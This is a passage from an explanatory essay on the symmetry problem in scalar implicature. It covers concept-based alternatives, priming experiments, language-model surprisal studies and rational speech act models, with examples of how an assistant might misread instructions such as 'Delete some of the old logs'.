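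The last, more general complaint is that a rule about words, even if it got every case right, would not explain why so many languages have a word for "all" but none for "some but not all". Buccola and colleagues think that "all" is the more basic concept, and that this explains both the vocabulary and the inference from "some" to "not all".

### Swapping concepts instead

This version of the rule works on the language of thought, a hypothetical mental code with a structure much like that of sentences. The rule has one operation, which replaces part of a thought with a single item of mental vocabulary. The item may be a concept, whether or not a word exists for it. It may also be a pointer to something already said, or an empty item, which deletes the part it replaces.

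The pointer serves the same purpose as Katzir's borrowed phrases. Because it stands for a whole phrase, a listener can't change anything inside it, which may explain Trinh and Haida's atomicity constraint. But the pointer doesn't help with the example of the glass that is not full, because swapping one concept still produces "not empty".

The view looks more promising for Swanson's example, "Going to confession is permitted". "Optional" is a single word, but the thought it expresses may well be "permitted and not required", which has the same structure as "some but not all". If people build the thought from those parts, "required" is the stronger competitor, and the view correctly predicts that "permitted" conveys "optional". This analysis of "optional" is a guess that would need its own evidence.

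Buccola and colleagues lean towards a graded version, in which every replacement carries a penalty. The penalty rises with the complexity of the new material and falls with the size of the part it replaces. It may also be lower for a concept that has its own word. They need this last assumption to explain a difference between Japanese and English. Japanese has separate words for an older brother (*ani*) and a younger one (*otooto*), as well as a general word, *kyoodai*. A Japanese speaker who uses the general word suggests that they don't know whether the brother is older or younger, but an English speaker who says "brother" doesn't suggest this, even though English speakers can presumably think about older brothers too.

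The examples of the brothers and the broken arms seem to conflict. French lacks a word for "both", but this doesn't affect the inference about arms, whereas the lack of English words for concepts like "older brother" does affect the inference about brothers. The theory can accommodate both examples if "both" is a simple concept for everyone and "older brother" is simple only for people with a word for it, but the authors say they have no way to put precise numbers on how simple a concept is.

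### The need for independent evidence

The main objection is that this reasoning can be circular. If a linguist calls "both" primitive because French speakers behave as though they were comparing "all" with it, the label only restates the inference it was meant to explain, and the theory is no better than a list of scales. Buccola and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call the move to concepts "potentially dangerous" because their theory may lose the predictive power of Katzir's rule.

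The number of alternatives is another worry. In slides for a 2021 talk, Buccola and colleagues cite a calculation by Salvador Mascarenhas that Katzir's operations yield (2n − 1)ⁿ · 2ⁿ⁻¹ alternatives for a source with n basic parts. That is more than 900,000 for five parts, and there are presumably more concepts than words. Buccola and colleagues hope that penalties will exclude most of these alternatives, but they leave the matter for later work.

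In reply to the main objection, they argue that primitiveness can be measured in two other ways. One is to compare vocabularies, since a concept with its own word in many unrelated languages is probably basic. The other is to use a task that doesn't require interpreting sentences, and they ran one as a proof of concept.

Forty-five English speakers, recruited online, tried to discover hidden rules. Each screen showed three or four boxes of coloured shapes that satisfied a rule and three or four that didn't, and the participant judged whether one more box satisfied it. The examples always fitted two rules. For instance, every accepted box might contain only squares, which fits both "some are squares" and "all are squares". On the critical trials, the last box satisfied only the weaker rule, so accepting it meant the participant had settled on "some".

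No box can satisfy both "all" and "some but not all", so the researchers compared each of them with "some". Roughly, they modelled the acceptance rate on critical trials as

α + γ(β − α)

where α is the rate for boxes that satisfied neither rule and β the rate for boxes that satisfied both. A γ near 1 means that people preferred the weaker rule, and a γ near 0 that they preferred the stronger one. When the stronger rule was "all", γ was lower by 0.58 than when it was "some but not all" (95% credible interval 0.41 to 0.75). People therefore took up "all" much more readily. A similar comparison favoured "none" over "some but not all", but the difference was only 0.19 and the evidence for it much weaker.

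Two reviewers pointed out a serious alternative explanation, which the authors accept. A participant with no preference among concepts, who simply reasoned well about coincidences, would produce the same pattern of answers. Suppose each box holds five objects and every pattern of squares and non-squares is equally likely. Of the 31 patterns with at least one square, only one is all squares. If the rule were "some", three accepted boxes would all be full of squares about once in 30,000 times, so anyone who sees three such boxes should conclude that the rule is "all". Three mixed boxes favour "some but not all" over "some" by a factor of only about 1.1. The authors considered using boxes of two objects to even out the odds, but participants might then think of "both" and "exactly one" instead, and the authors propose no way to control for this.

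They also can't rule out that people solved the puzzle by putting the rules into words, in which case the puzzle measured the length of English phrases after all. Showing that people prefer "none" to "some but not all" also solves only part of the problem for the inference from "not all" to "some". "Some" is surely a good primitive too, so it ought to compete with "none" and cancel the inference, much as in the homework example. The authors sketch three possible solutions but test none of them. So far, the reply shows what independent evidence might look like but supplies little, if any.

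### Bringing an alternative to mind

Psychologists have also tested how making an alternative more salient affects the inference. Rees and Bott (2018), in *The role of alternative salience in the derivation of scalar implicatures*, showed people a sentence such as "Some of the letters are A" above two cards. One card held nine As and the other read "Better Picture?". Choosing the second card suggests that the person understood "some but not all". Two other trials, called primes, came before each of these trials. Weak primes forced the literal reading of "some", strong primes forced "some but not all", and alternative primes used the unsaid word, as in "All of the letters are G". The experiment also covered numbers ("There are four…") and ad hoc sentences, such as "There is a V" for a card with a V and a C.

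With 100 students, strong and alternative primes both led to more "Better Picture?" choices than weak primes did, and their effects hardly differed. The Bayes factor for a difference between them was 0.11, which means the data were about nine times more likely if there was no difference. A second experiment with another 100 people gave the same result. Rees and Bott concluded that once an alternative is salient enough, the inference follows automatically.

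They had no neutral condition, though, so the weak primes might have lowered the rate without the others raising it. In *Symmetric alternatives and semantic uncertainty modulate scalar inference*, Waldon and Degen (2020) tested 480 people recruited online and added a neutral baseline in which the primes were sums. Weak primes lowered the rate well below this baseline, but mentioning "all" did not raise the rate above it.

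Waldon and Degen's other change bears directly on symmetry. One group saw "all" as the alternative, and three other groups saw a version of its rival: "only some", "some but not all", or a longer form that stated the denial in a separate clause. If people had treated the rival as an alternative, those three groups should have strengthened less. For numbers, the odds of choosing "Better Picture?" in the group that saw phrases like "four but no more than four" were about a third of those in the "all" group, and both of the longer forms had a similar effect on ad hoc sentences. These comparisons were unplanned. For "some", they found no such evidence, and in the "some but not all" group, choices of "Better Picture?" were if anything more common right after the phrase than at baseline.

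That counts against Katzir's rule, which allows any phrase already in the conversation, and equally against Buccola and colleagues' account, in which a pointer makes the same phrase count as simple. A defender of either could fairly reply that a series of unconnected picture trials is not much like a conversation.

Marty, Cowan and colleagues (2021), in *What primes what*, suspected that nearby primes had somewhat influenced the baseline trials in that study, so they moved theirs to a separate block at the start. With 56 participants, strong primes raised the rate above baseline only for ad hoc sentences. For "some" and numbers, the whole effect came from weak primes lowering it. In another experiment, with 179 people, participants were more likely to take "There is a square" to mean "and nothing else" after "There is a cross and a triangle", but not after a simple sentence about a different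 symbol. Both kinds of sentence are alternatives under Fox and Katzir's theory, so it doesn't explain the difference. A sentence with "and" may simply teach people that descriptions in this task list everything on the card.

The unsaid "all" probably plays some part in understanding "some". Bott and Frisson (2022), in *Salient alternatives facilitate implicatures*, trained students to answer "false" to sentences like "Some elephants are mammals", which is correct if "some" means "some but not all". The students gave that answer about 200 milliseconds faster just after a sentence such as "All lions are mammals" than after control sentences, though no more often. In *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension*, people were worse at noticing when a later memory test replaced "some" with "all" than when it replaced "all" with "some". But people would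 behave the same way in all these experiments whether they had activated the word "all" or the concept.

### Testing words against meanings

People draw some inferences far more often than others. In one earlier study, everyone took "sometimes" to mean "not always", but only 4% took "ugly" to mean "not hideous". *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) uses this variation to tell the two views apart, by testing whether people draw an inference more often when they would have expected the unstated alternative.

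They estimated expectations with two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. Given "The elephant is big, but not…", such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The word-based measure is the surprisal of the alternative that the human participants were asked about, here "enormous", which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The meaning-based measure also gives credit for words like "huge":

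−log [ Σₐ P(a) · sim(a, s) / Σₐ sim(a, s) ]

Here s is the tested word, a ranges over candidate words, and sim is a standard measure of how similar two words are in meaning. For "big", GPT-2 gave its highest probability to "huge", so the meaning of "enormous" was expected even though the word itself was not.

The results for pairs of different words came from four earlier studies, by Ronai and Xiang, Pankratz and van Tiel, Gotzner and colleagues, and van Tiel and colleagues. Negative correlations mean that inferences were rarer when the alternative was more surprising.

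| Human data | Word pairs | Surprisal of the word | Surprisal of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronai and Xiang | 57 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Pankratz and van Tiel | 50 | Not significant | −0.34 |
| Gotzner and colleagues | 67 | Not significant | −0.42 |
| van Tiel and colleagues | 39 | Not significant | −0.17, not significant |

The exception is the smallest dataset, with 28 participants. Hu and colleagues also examined 1,363 sentences with "some" from recorded telephone calls, which 243 people had rated for how strongly each suggested "not all". Both measures correlated with the ratings, at −0.40 and −0.43. When the analysis included both measures and the factors already known to matter, such as whether the speaker said "some of the", only the meaning-based measure still predicted the ratings.

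This is the best evidence for the second view, but it supports only part of it. A correlation of −0.4 accounts for about a sixth of the variation. Every candidate was an English word, so the study didn't test thoughts that have no word. It also doesn't show that the alternatives are primitive concepts, since a concept can be expected without being primitive. The word-based view can also explain the inference reasonably well. If "huge" is an alternative to "big", the listener infers that the elephant isn't huge, and it follows that it isn't enormous either. But the word-based view can't easily explain why the inference should be stronger for some pairs than for others.

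### When the listener has different concepts

Buccola and colleagues write about people, who presumably share most of their basic concepts. An AI system may not share its user's basic concepts. One can infer from the theory that this would cause misunderstandings, but no experiment supports the inference. If thoughts serve as alternatives, the ones that matter are those that came easily to the user, and a system that built alternatives from its own concepts could easily rule out the wrong ones.

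An agent might have two deletion tools, one that moves files to a recycling folder and one that erases them permanently, and treat both as basic. If a user who thinks of deletion as a single thing says "Delete the March logs," the agent is in the position of a Japanese listener who hears *kyoodai*. It could conclude that the user hasn't decided between the two kinds of deletion, when the user never had two kinds in mind.

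The opposite mistake would be harder to notice. An accountant who always distinguishes closed accounts from settled ones might say "Archive the closed accounts", meaning that the settled ones should stay where they are. An agent that treated the two as the same would archive both and see no reason to ask.

Words have a practical advantage over concepts because both the user and the agent can see them. An agent can look up whether English has a word for "all", but it has to guess which distinctions a particular user naturally makes. Its best evidence is probably how that user has talked before. For example, someone who wrote "purge" in one message and "move to the recycling folder" in another evidently distinguishes two kinds of deletion.

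## Third view: admit every alternative and weigh it by its cost

An agent that relies on sentence structure or on people's concepts has to decide what counts as an alternative before it reasons about the speaker. Probabilistic models of conversation can avoid that decision by treating any sentence as a possible alternative and giving long ones little weight, because speakers seldom bother to say them.

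The best-known model of this kind is the rational speech act model, which Michael Frank, Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller set out in two papers in 2012 and 2013. In *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference* (2016), Bergen, Levy and Goodman gave each utterance a cost and proposed that these costs solve the symmetry problem.

### The equations

The model turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation. It starts with an imaginary listener who takes every sentence literally. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a second, more sophisticated listener works backwards from the words to what the speaker meant. If the speaker knows the facts, four lines are enough:

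1. L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)
2. U(u | w) = log L₀(w | u) − c(u)
3. S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(λ · U(u | w))
4. L₁(w | u) ∝ P(w) · S₁(u | w)

Here u is an utterance and w is a world, one way things could be. P(w) is the prior probability of w, or how likely w seemed before anyone spoke. ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step in lines 1, 3 and 4 is to divide by a total that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

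In line 1, the literal listener, L₀, discards the worlds where the utterance is false and leaves the odds among the others unchanged. Line 2 gives the utterance's utility, U. The first term is zero if the utterance would make the literal listener certain of the right world, and more negative the less confident the listener would be in that world. The second term subtracts the cost c(u), the time or effort it takes to produce the utterance. Bergen and colleagues don't specify exactly what determines cost and assume only that it rises with the number of words.

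Line 3 uses the softmax rule to give the probability that the speaker, S₁, chooses each utterance. Researchers who study how machines infer goals apply the same rule to actions. The rationality parameter λ is positive. When it is close to zero, the speaker chooses almost at random, and when it is large, the speaker nearly always picks the utterance with the highest utility. In line 4, the pragmatic listener, L₁, uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior probability of each world with the probability that a speaker in that world would have chosen the utterance.

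The process can continue with a second speaker who addresses L₁, a second pragmatic listener who reasons about that speaker, and so on. If the speaker may not know which world is real, line 2 averages over the worlds that fit what the speaker has observed.

### "Some" with both rivals admitted

Suppose the user who typed "Delete some of the old logs" is equally likely, beforehand, to want all of them gone or to want to keep some. The user could have said "some", "all" or "some but not all". Only the last has a cost, c, and λ is 1.

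"Some" is true in both worlds, so it leaves the literal listener at 1/2 for each. The other two utterances identify their world with certainty. When λ is 1, exp(U) is simply the literal listener's probability multiplied by e^−c, which gives these weights:

| What the user wants | "some" | "all" | "some but not all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deleted | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Some kept | 1/2 | 0 | e^−c |

Dividing by the row totals gives the speaker's probabilities. A user who wants everything deleted says "some" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. A user who wants to keep some says it with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + e^−c), which is 1 / (1 + 2e^−c). Because the priors are equal they cancel, and the pragmatic listener's probability that the user wants to keep some is

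[1 / (1 + 2e^−c)] / [1 / (1 + 2e^−c) + 1/3] = 3 / (4 + 2e^−c)

| Cost of "some but not all" | e^−c | Chance of "some" if the user wants to keep some | Listener's probability of "not all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Utterance removed | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If "some but not all" has a cost of 0, the listener can't learn from "some" whether the user means all. Any positive cost shifts the listener toward "not all", because a user who wants to keep some logs now has a reason to say just "some", while a user who wants them all deleted can still say "all" at no cost. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, point out that leaving an utterance out of the model amounts to giving it an infinite cost. Katzir's complexity limit is therefore an extreme version of this view,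 in which every cost is either zero or infinite.

A probability of 0.63 is a weak basis for leaving files in place, let alone for deleting any. The inference is stronger if the speaker is more rational or if there are more rounds of reasoning. With λ at 4 and the cost still at 1, the probability is 0.93. Without "some but not all" as an alternative, the listener's probability of "all" falls over successive rounds from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/6, then 1/8. But the theory doesn't determine λ or the number of rounds people go through, so whoever builds an agent has to estimate both from how people behave.

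The model also easily handles alternatives that are not logically stronger than the sentence used, which were awkward for the complexity limit. Bergen and colleagues imagine two green objects, a ball and an oddly shaped thing that is hard to describe. "The object that I saw is green" then suggests the odd one, because a speaker who had seen the ball could have said "ball", and this inference doesn't require a scale of words. Similarly, "Compress the March logs" suggests leaving April alone, provided that "March but not April" has a slightly higher cost than "March and April".

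Bergen and colleagues conclude that the model may need no categorical limit on alternatives, so every grammatical sentence could count as one. They call their evidence "suggestive — though not decisive", and they still choose the utterances in their examples case by case.

Admitting every sentence would be harder than in the small example, because it would also admit every paraphrase. If there were eight ways of saying "some but not all", each with a cost of 2, the probability of "not all" would fall from 0.70 to 0.49. Adding eight equally long ways of saying "all" would raise it only to 0.62. The meaning of "some" would then depend on how many long paraphrases of each message a language has, which seems odd.

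### Alternatives of the same length

Cost can't separate symmetric alternatives of equal length. "Optional" and "required" are one word each, so "permitted" belongs in the first row of the table, at 0.50. ("Didn't do all of the homework" is easier for the model because the rival "did some" is less informative, since it leaves open that John did everything.) A defender could instead base cost on how likely people are to use a message regardless of what they want to convey, an interpretation that Cremers and colleagues mention. Measuring this might show that "required" is the more common word, but that would have to be checked for each pair.

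There is a similar difficulty with sentences that mean the same thing. "John has the ability to finish the homework" suggests that he won't, whereas "John can finish the homework" doesn't. In the model, the speaker's probabilities for two such sentences differ by the same factor in every world,

S(u | w) = S(u′ | w) · e^(λ(c(u′) − c(u)))

and a factor that is the same in every world cancels in line 4. The longer sentence is rarer, but the listener interprets it in exactly the same way. Bergen and colleagues prove that this holds however many rounds of reasoning there are. Their remedy is to make the listener uncertain about what the words mean as well as about the world, an extension they call lexical uncertainty.

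A third case comes from work by Daniel Asherov, Fox and Katzir. *Iterated Rationality Models and Conjunctive Readings of Disjunctions*, Frischoff's 2025 master's thesis at Tel Aviv University, describes it. One crate holds a banana and a pear, and another holds a banana, a pear and an apple. "Pick the crate with a banana" is unacceptable here because it fits both. If a speaker mentions one fruit from the intended crate at random, the chance of "banana" is 1/2 for the first crate and 1/3 for the second, so a listener with no initial preference should give the first crate a probability of 0.6. Probabilistic models of this family therefore predict that the sentence picks out the crate with fewer fruits. An agent that reasoned this way, if told to open "the folder with a spreadsheet in it", would open whichever of two such folders had fewer files instead of noticing that the description fits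 both.

### When one outcome was likely all along

So far each world has been equally likely. Suppose instead that this user wants the whole folder emptied nine times out of ten, and that "some but not all" has a cost of 1. After "some", the literal listener is 90% sure that everything should go. A user who wants that says "some" with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.47, and a user who wants to keep a few logs says it with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.37) = 0.21. The pragmatic listener's probability that everything should go is then

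(0.9 × 0.47) / (0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.21) = 0.95

The agent was 90% sure that it should empty the folder, and the word "some" has made it more confident. No competent assistant would understand the instruction that way, though the reasoning has some logic to it. Given what the literal listener expects, "some" is a very poor way to convey that certain logs should stay, so a user who wanted that would probably have said so explicitly.

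Cremers and colleagues call this effect anti-exhaustivity, and they work out when it occurs. Take a sentence A, such as "Mary came", where it also matters whether B is true. On hearing A, the first pragmatic listener becomes more confident of B whenever

log P(A and B) − log P(A and not B) > c("A and not B") − c("A and B")

The left side measures how strongly prior beliefs favour B, and the right side measures the extra cost of denying B rather than asserting it. In the log example, where "all" corresponds to "A and B", that extra cost is 1, so the inference reverses once the prior probability of "all" exceeds about 73%.

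Fox and Katzir (2020), in *Notes on iterated rationality models of scalar implicatures*, argue that people don't behave like this. If John says "I like some of my children", the listener may fairly conclude that he doesn't like all of them, although parents usually do. The listener can reply "That can't be true, I'm convinced you like all of them", but it makes no sense to reply that he surely likes just some. This is a judgement about one example, though it is hard to dispute.

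Their other main example is "You may take the Ford or the Porsche tonight", which gives the listener a free choice. Michael Franke had derived this inference in a related model, in which the listener settles on the single most probable interpretation. Suppose first that a speaker chooses at random among whichever of these sentences are true: "You may take the Ford", "You may take the Porsche" and the "or" sentence. If only the Ford is allowed, two of them are true, and each has a 1/2 chance of being chosen. If both cars are allowed, all three are true, and each has a 1/3 chance. The listener therefore takes "You may take the Ford" to mean that only the Ford is allowed, and likewise for the Porsche. The "or" sentence fits those two worlds equally well, so the listener can't yet assign it to either. But each of those worlds already has its own sentence, so the listener assigns the "or" sentence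 to the remaining world, where both cars are allowed.

That derivation requires permission to take only the Porsche and permission to take only the Ford to be exactly equally likely. If the first is even slightly likelier, the model matches the sentence with "or" to the Porsche world in the first round and predicts that the hearer may take the Porsche and not the Ford. Fox and Katzir's figures include a ratio of 0.9999 to 1. They conclude that if the mind uses probabilities for these inferences at all, those probabilities must be fixed within the language system and independent of what anyone believes about cars.

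In *RSA vs IBR*, a 2023 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rebuilt Franke's derivation as a rational speech act model, in which listeners keep their degrees of belief and needn't settle on one interpretation. The derivation still fails unless the two priors are exactly equal, and it also fails if the speaker prefers simpler sentences. This is a problem for the third view, because a cost amounts to a preference for simpler sentences. The cost that gives "some" the right interpretation prevents "or" from getting its right interpretation, at least in this version of the model.

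Supporters of probabilistic models often cite evidence that people infer "not all" more readily when the speaker is likely to know the facts. Fox and Katzir reply that every major theory predicts this. People use what is likely to decide who had the telescope in "Kim saw the student with the telescope", but nobody concludes that grammar itself contains probabilities. Likewise, a listener could use probabilities to decide whether a sentence contains a silent "only", or which alternatives it applies to, even if the "only" itself works by plain logic. This reply seems right, and it would also apply to the correlations that Hu and colleagues found between how expected an alternative is and how often people draw the inference.

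### Sandwich, or sandwich and soup?

Cremers and colleagues tested how prior beliefs affect both speakers and listeners. Participants recruited online read about Alex, who could buy a sandwich for lunch, either alone or with soup at a discount. The price of the deal ranged from $12, which made the soup free, to $19, which saved a dollar. Each participant first used a slider to say how likely Alex was to order the soup if she ordered the sandwich. The average answer was 70%.

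One group then learned what Alex had ordered and typed what she would say if someone asked. The other group read that Alex had answered "The sandwich" or "The sandwich and the soup", and used a second slider to rate how likely it now was that she had ordered soup. In the first group, 224 of the 237 recruits passed an arithmetic check, as did 222 of the 239 in the second.

When Alex had bought both, none of the 72 people who typed an answer wrote only "the sandwich". When she had bought only the sandwich, people who had expected her to buy soup were somewhat more likely to say explicitly that she had bought nothing else, with answers like "just the sandwich" (p = 0.026). The model predicts this second effect, which counts in its favour.

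Listeners who read "The sandwich" thought soup was more likely if they had expected it beforehand. But only 15 of 147 became more confident of soup after reading it, and most of them had started out doubtful. The model predicts such increases among the people who started out most confident, so these answers look like mistakes in using the slider.

The results also show that the two groups did not reason about each other as the model assumes. Nobody typed "the sandwich" for an order that included soup, so a listener who knew this should have given soup a probability close to zero after that answer, whatever they had expected beforehand. The actual listeners gave it a higher probability. The researchers also fitted a model speaker to the listeners' behaviour, and it matched what people typed only if saying "the sandwich and the soup" had a large negative cost, as if people preferred the longer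 answer.

The length of the typed answers also gave a measure of cost. Answers like "the sandwich and the soup" averaged 35.8 characters, and answers like "just the sandwich" averaged 35.7. The two symmetric alternatives were almost equally long in this setting, so a theory that relies on length cannot distinguish them.

The researchers compared nine versions of the model, first letting the two costs differ and then, in an analysis they added afterwards, making them equal. In six versions, "the sandwich" can also mean "only the sandwich". Five of these allow no other extra meaning, as if the phrase could contain the silent "only". The sixth, unrestricted lexical uncertainty, also lets the phrase mean "the sandwich and the soup", so it counts as a "no" in the table. The AIC scores below fall with a closer fit and rise with extra parameters, so lower is better.

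| Version | Silent "only"? | Costs may differ | Costs equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationist, version 1 | Yes | 492 | 514 |
| Supervaluationist, version 2 | Yes | 509 | 529 |
| Lexical intentions, version 1 | Yes | 551 | 555 |
| Lexical intentions, version 2 | Yes | 593 | 591 |
| Lexical uncertainty with "only" | Yes | 593 | 591 |
| Wonky worlds | No | 492 | 591 |
| Wonky worlds, Bayesian version | No | 561 | 670 |
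| Lexical uncertainty, unrestricted | No | 653 | 671 |
| Baseline | No | 659 | 674 |

The baseline, the four-equation model with one more round for the speaker, came last both times. When its costs were free parameters, the best fit gave "the sandwich and the soup" a cost of 0 and its alternative a cost of 2.3, which hardly matches what people typed.

In the supervaluationist version, the speaker knows that "the sandwich" could mean "only the sandwich" and can't tell which meaning the listener will choose. If the whole order matters, a speaker who bought soup avoids the phrase because one of its meanings would be false. If only the sandwich matters, the phrase is harmless. So the answer never makes listeners more confident that there was soup, though they may still suspect it.

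Judith Degen, Michael Henry Tessler and Goodman proposed the wonky worlds version in 2015. In it, a listener who hears a surprising remark considers whether the speaker is assuming something unusual about the situation. This version tied for first place when costs could differ, but it put a weight of 0.86 on a flat prior rather than on the beliefs people had reported. When costs were equal, that weight rose to 1, so the reported beliefs had no effect on the model.

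Earlier experiments gave less consistent results. In 2019 Wilcox and Spector reported that priors affected interpretation but not production. They even reported some anti-exhaustivity, though the model fitted well only with highly implausible costs. In a later paper with Cremers, they described those results as too noisy for firm conclusions. In *Are Narrow Focus Exhaustivity Inferences Bayesian Inferences?* (2021), Schreiber and Onea ran two experiments and found strong evidence against the prediction that the inference weakens as its opposite becomes more likely. Their first experiment seemed to show some weakening, but the raw slider answers stayed constant, so the effect may have come from how they rescaled those answers.

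For an agent, what people typed matters more than where they put the slider, because the agent needs to know what a user who wanted both things would have written. Zero in 72 suggests such omissions are rare, but it doesn't exclude a true rate of about 4%. Suppose 4% of people who want both say plain "the sandwich", and half of those who want only the sandwich do, which is roughly what the study found. If soup was 90% likely beforehand, it is still about 42% likely after the user says "the sandwich". So an agent can't ignore a strong expectation, even if speakers almost never leave out something they want.

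### Flat priors and other repairs

One could answer the problem of priors by accepting Fox and Katzir's conclusion and keeping real beliefs out of the calculation. Schwarz suggests, in another blog post, that the mind might have a dedicated module for common implicatures, which would ignore what speaker and listener are likely to know. The model could then use flat priors to derive "not all" from "some", regardless of how likely parents are to be fond of their children.

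But a flat prior depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Cremers and colleagues show this with fifteen marbles, and the same is true of ten logs. If the question is whether every log should go, a flat prior gives "all" a probability of 1/2. If the question is how many should go, the probability is 1/10, and if it is which ones, 1/1,023. Fox and Katzir use the set of alternatives to determine the possibilities, and note that anyone who admits every sentence as an alternative must get the possibilities from somewhere else. The third view was meant to avoid choosing the alternatives in advance, but with flat priors it still requires at least choosing a question.

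Frischoff fixes a different problem in Franke's method, which gives the wrong result for three options. "You are allowed to eat the cake, the ice cream or the fruit" should leave all three open, but the method fails here because its speaker chooses at random among true sentences. Frischoff's speaker prefers sentences with more true parts. When cake and ice cream are allowed and fruit isn't, "cake or ice cream" scores 3, because the sentence and both its halves are true, while "cake or fruit" scores only 2. This gives the right result for any number of options. However, the method uses Katzir's deletion operation to find the parts, and it still gives wrong results if the priors are real beliefs. Frischoff therefore also favours a self-contained system with flat priors, which would handle the crates correctly too.

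The supervaluationist version keeps real priors. Spector (2025), in *An alternative to Presuppositional Exhaustification*, develops it into a general account that combines probabilistic reasoning with the silent "only". Informativeness and cost still influence whether someone says "the sandwich" or "just the sandwich", but the silent "only", rather than informativeness or cost, explains why "the sandwich" can't come to mean "the sandwich and the soup". The unrestricted lexical uncertainty version, in which Cremers and colleagues allowed both strengthened meanings and left the choice to costs and priors, did almost as badly as the baseline.

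## Fourth view: limit the conclusions instead of the alternatives

In several of the models that did well on the sandwich experiment, "the sandwich" could never come to mean "the sandwich and the soup". Schwarz and Wagner base a general solution to the symmetry problem on restricting conclusions in this way. In their view, a listener may deny any alternative, however long, but must reject the resulting interpretation if a sentence no more complex than the speaker's expresses it literally.

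In the notation of Katzir's principle, the rule forbids strengthening φ to a meaning m if there is a sentence ψ such that

ψ ≲ φ and ⟦ψ⟧ = m.

This view can use Katzir's measure of complexity. Katzir applies it to the sentences that a listener may deny, while Schwarz and Wagner apply it to other ways of expressing the conclusion.

The first example is "Some players responded." If the listener denies the alternative "All players responded", the sentence comes to mean that some did and some didn't. Saying that literally takes a more complex sentence, such as "Some but not all players responded", so the rule lets the listener draw this conclusion. If the listener instead denies "Not all players responded", the sentence comes to mean that they all did. The rule blocks this conclusion because "All players responded" means the same thing and is as simple as the original. For the same reason, "Delete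 some of the old logs" can't come to mean that all of them should be deleted.

The rule treats strengthening as a kind of abbreviation. Speakers leave things for listeners to infer because it saves words, and a speaker who means "all" saves nothing by saying "some". Schwarz and Wagner suggest that the rule may follow from Grice's maxims of Manner, though they don't derive it. Their 2026 article, *Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives*, keeps the rule and relies on context for the rest of the solution.

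### When the rival is just as short

Katzir's complexity limit and the blocking rule give the same result for "some" when the troublesome alternative uses "not all", which needs an extra word. Their results differ when that alternative is short. "Some players were inside" conveys that not all of them were. The complexity limit excludes the alternative "Not all players were inside", but swapping "inside" for "outside" gives "Some players were outside", which means the same thing and is no longer than the original. The limit therefore admits both symmetric alternatives, "All players were inside" and "Some players were outside", and innocent exclusion denies neither. The blocking rule still prevents the unwanted conclusion that all the players were inside, because "All players were inside" is a simple way to express it.

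"Some players have not responded" works similarly. It never conveys that nobody responded, although a listener could infer this by denying the shorter sentence "Some players have responded". Atomicity doesn't rule out this inference, since the negation comes from the speaker's own sentence rather than a borrowed phrase. Blocking does, because a speaker can say just as simply that no players have responded.

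The same check deals with several earlier problem cases. "John didn't do all of the homework" can't mean that he did none, because the speaker could have said "John didn't do any of the homework." Likewise, "The glass isn't full" can't mean that the glass is empty, because the speaker could have said "The glass is empty." In Trinh and Haida's example about the Korean War draft, "John passed some of the tests" can't mean that he passed them all, however much the listener cares about failed tests, because the speaker could have said "all."

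Fox and Katzir could defend their theory by appealing to focus, which is roughly the part of a sentence the speaker stresses. Their theory lets alternatives differ from the speaker's sentence only in that part. If the focus is on "some", then "all" can replace it but "outside" can't replace "inside", and the right inference follows. Schwarz and Wagner reply that focus on "inside" alone should then produce the opposite inference, that all the players were inside, which nobody draws. Focus on both words should produce no inference, and neither should an answer to "What happened?", where the whole sentence has focus. Yet the sentence conveys "not all" whichever words the speaker stresses. Schwarz and Wagner rely on their own judgements here, but anyone can check them by saying the sentence aloud.

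### Listeners do deny longer sentences

The complexity limit also implies that listeners never deny a sentence more complex than the one they heard, unless the conversation has supplied the extra material. This prediction is hard to test on plain "some" sentences, where denying both symmetric alternatives produces a contradiction. Schwarz and Wagner therefore look at sentences where both alternatives can be false at once.

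Suppose someone asks exactly what a detective has concluded so far, and the answer is "The detective concluded that Jed stole some of the books." A detective who is still investigating may have concluded neither that Jed stole all of the books nor that he didn't. The listener can therefore infer that the detective reached neither conclusion, and Schwarz and Wagner find that listeners do. A third person can object, "No! The detective also concluded that Jed did not steal all of them!" They can just as naturally object that the detective also concluded that Jed left the jewels, or even that Jed left the jewels unless they were inside the books. These alternatives are all more complex than the original answer. The blocking rule permits the inferences because there is no short way to say that the detective concluded this much and nothing further.

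Hirsch and Schwarz, in *Constraining alternatives*, find the same pattern with the spoken word "only". "Mary only said that it rained" conveys that Mary said neither that it snowed nor that it didn't snow. "Al only has to cook" is false if Al must also clean or shop, even if he can choose which. So "only" must rule out the longer sentence "Al has to clean or shop".

In other examples, the objection sounds odd, as when someone answers "Every week, some players responded" with "Wait, I thought that every week some of them did not respond!" Schwarz and Wagner admit that this case may be harder to explain, though they think the objection sounds better if somebody has asked for an exact report. Some comparable objections about requirements also sound odd until the context makes precision matter. Perhaps the objection in the detective example, too, sounds natural largely because someone requested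 an exact account, which invites people to object to anything left out. But the complexity limit rules out such denials in every context, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it, and "Mary only said that it rained" seems to be one.

### Candy and floss

Schwarz and Wagner also reject Fox and Katzir's claim that context can't choose between symmetric alternatives. Their evidence is a pair of short conversations, the first of which adapts an example from *The Symmetry Problem*. Someone asks two children what they do to protect their teeth. The first child says "I brush my teeth" and adds "I don't eat candy." The second says only "I brush my teeth", which suggests that the second child does eat candy. If the first child adds "I don't floss" instead, the same answer from the second child suggests that the second child doesn't floss either.

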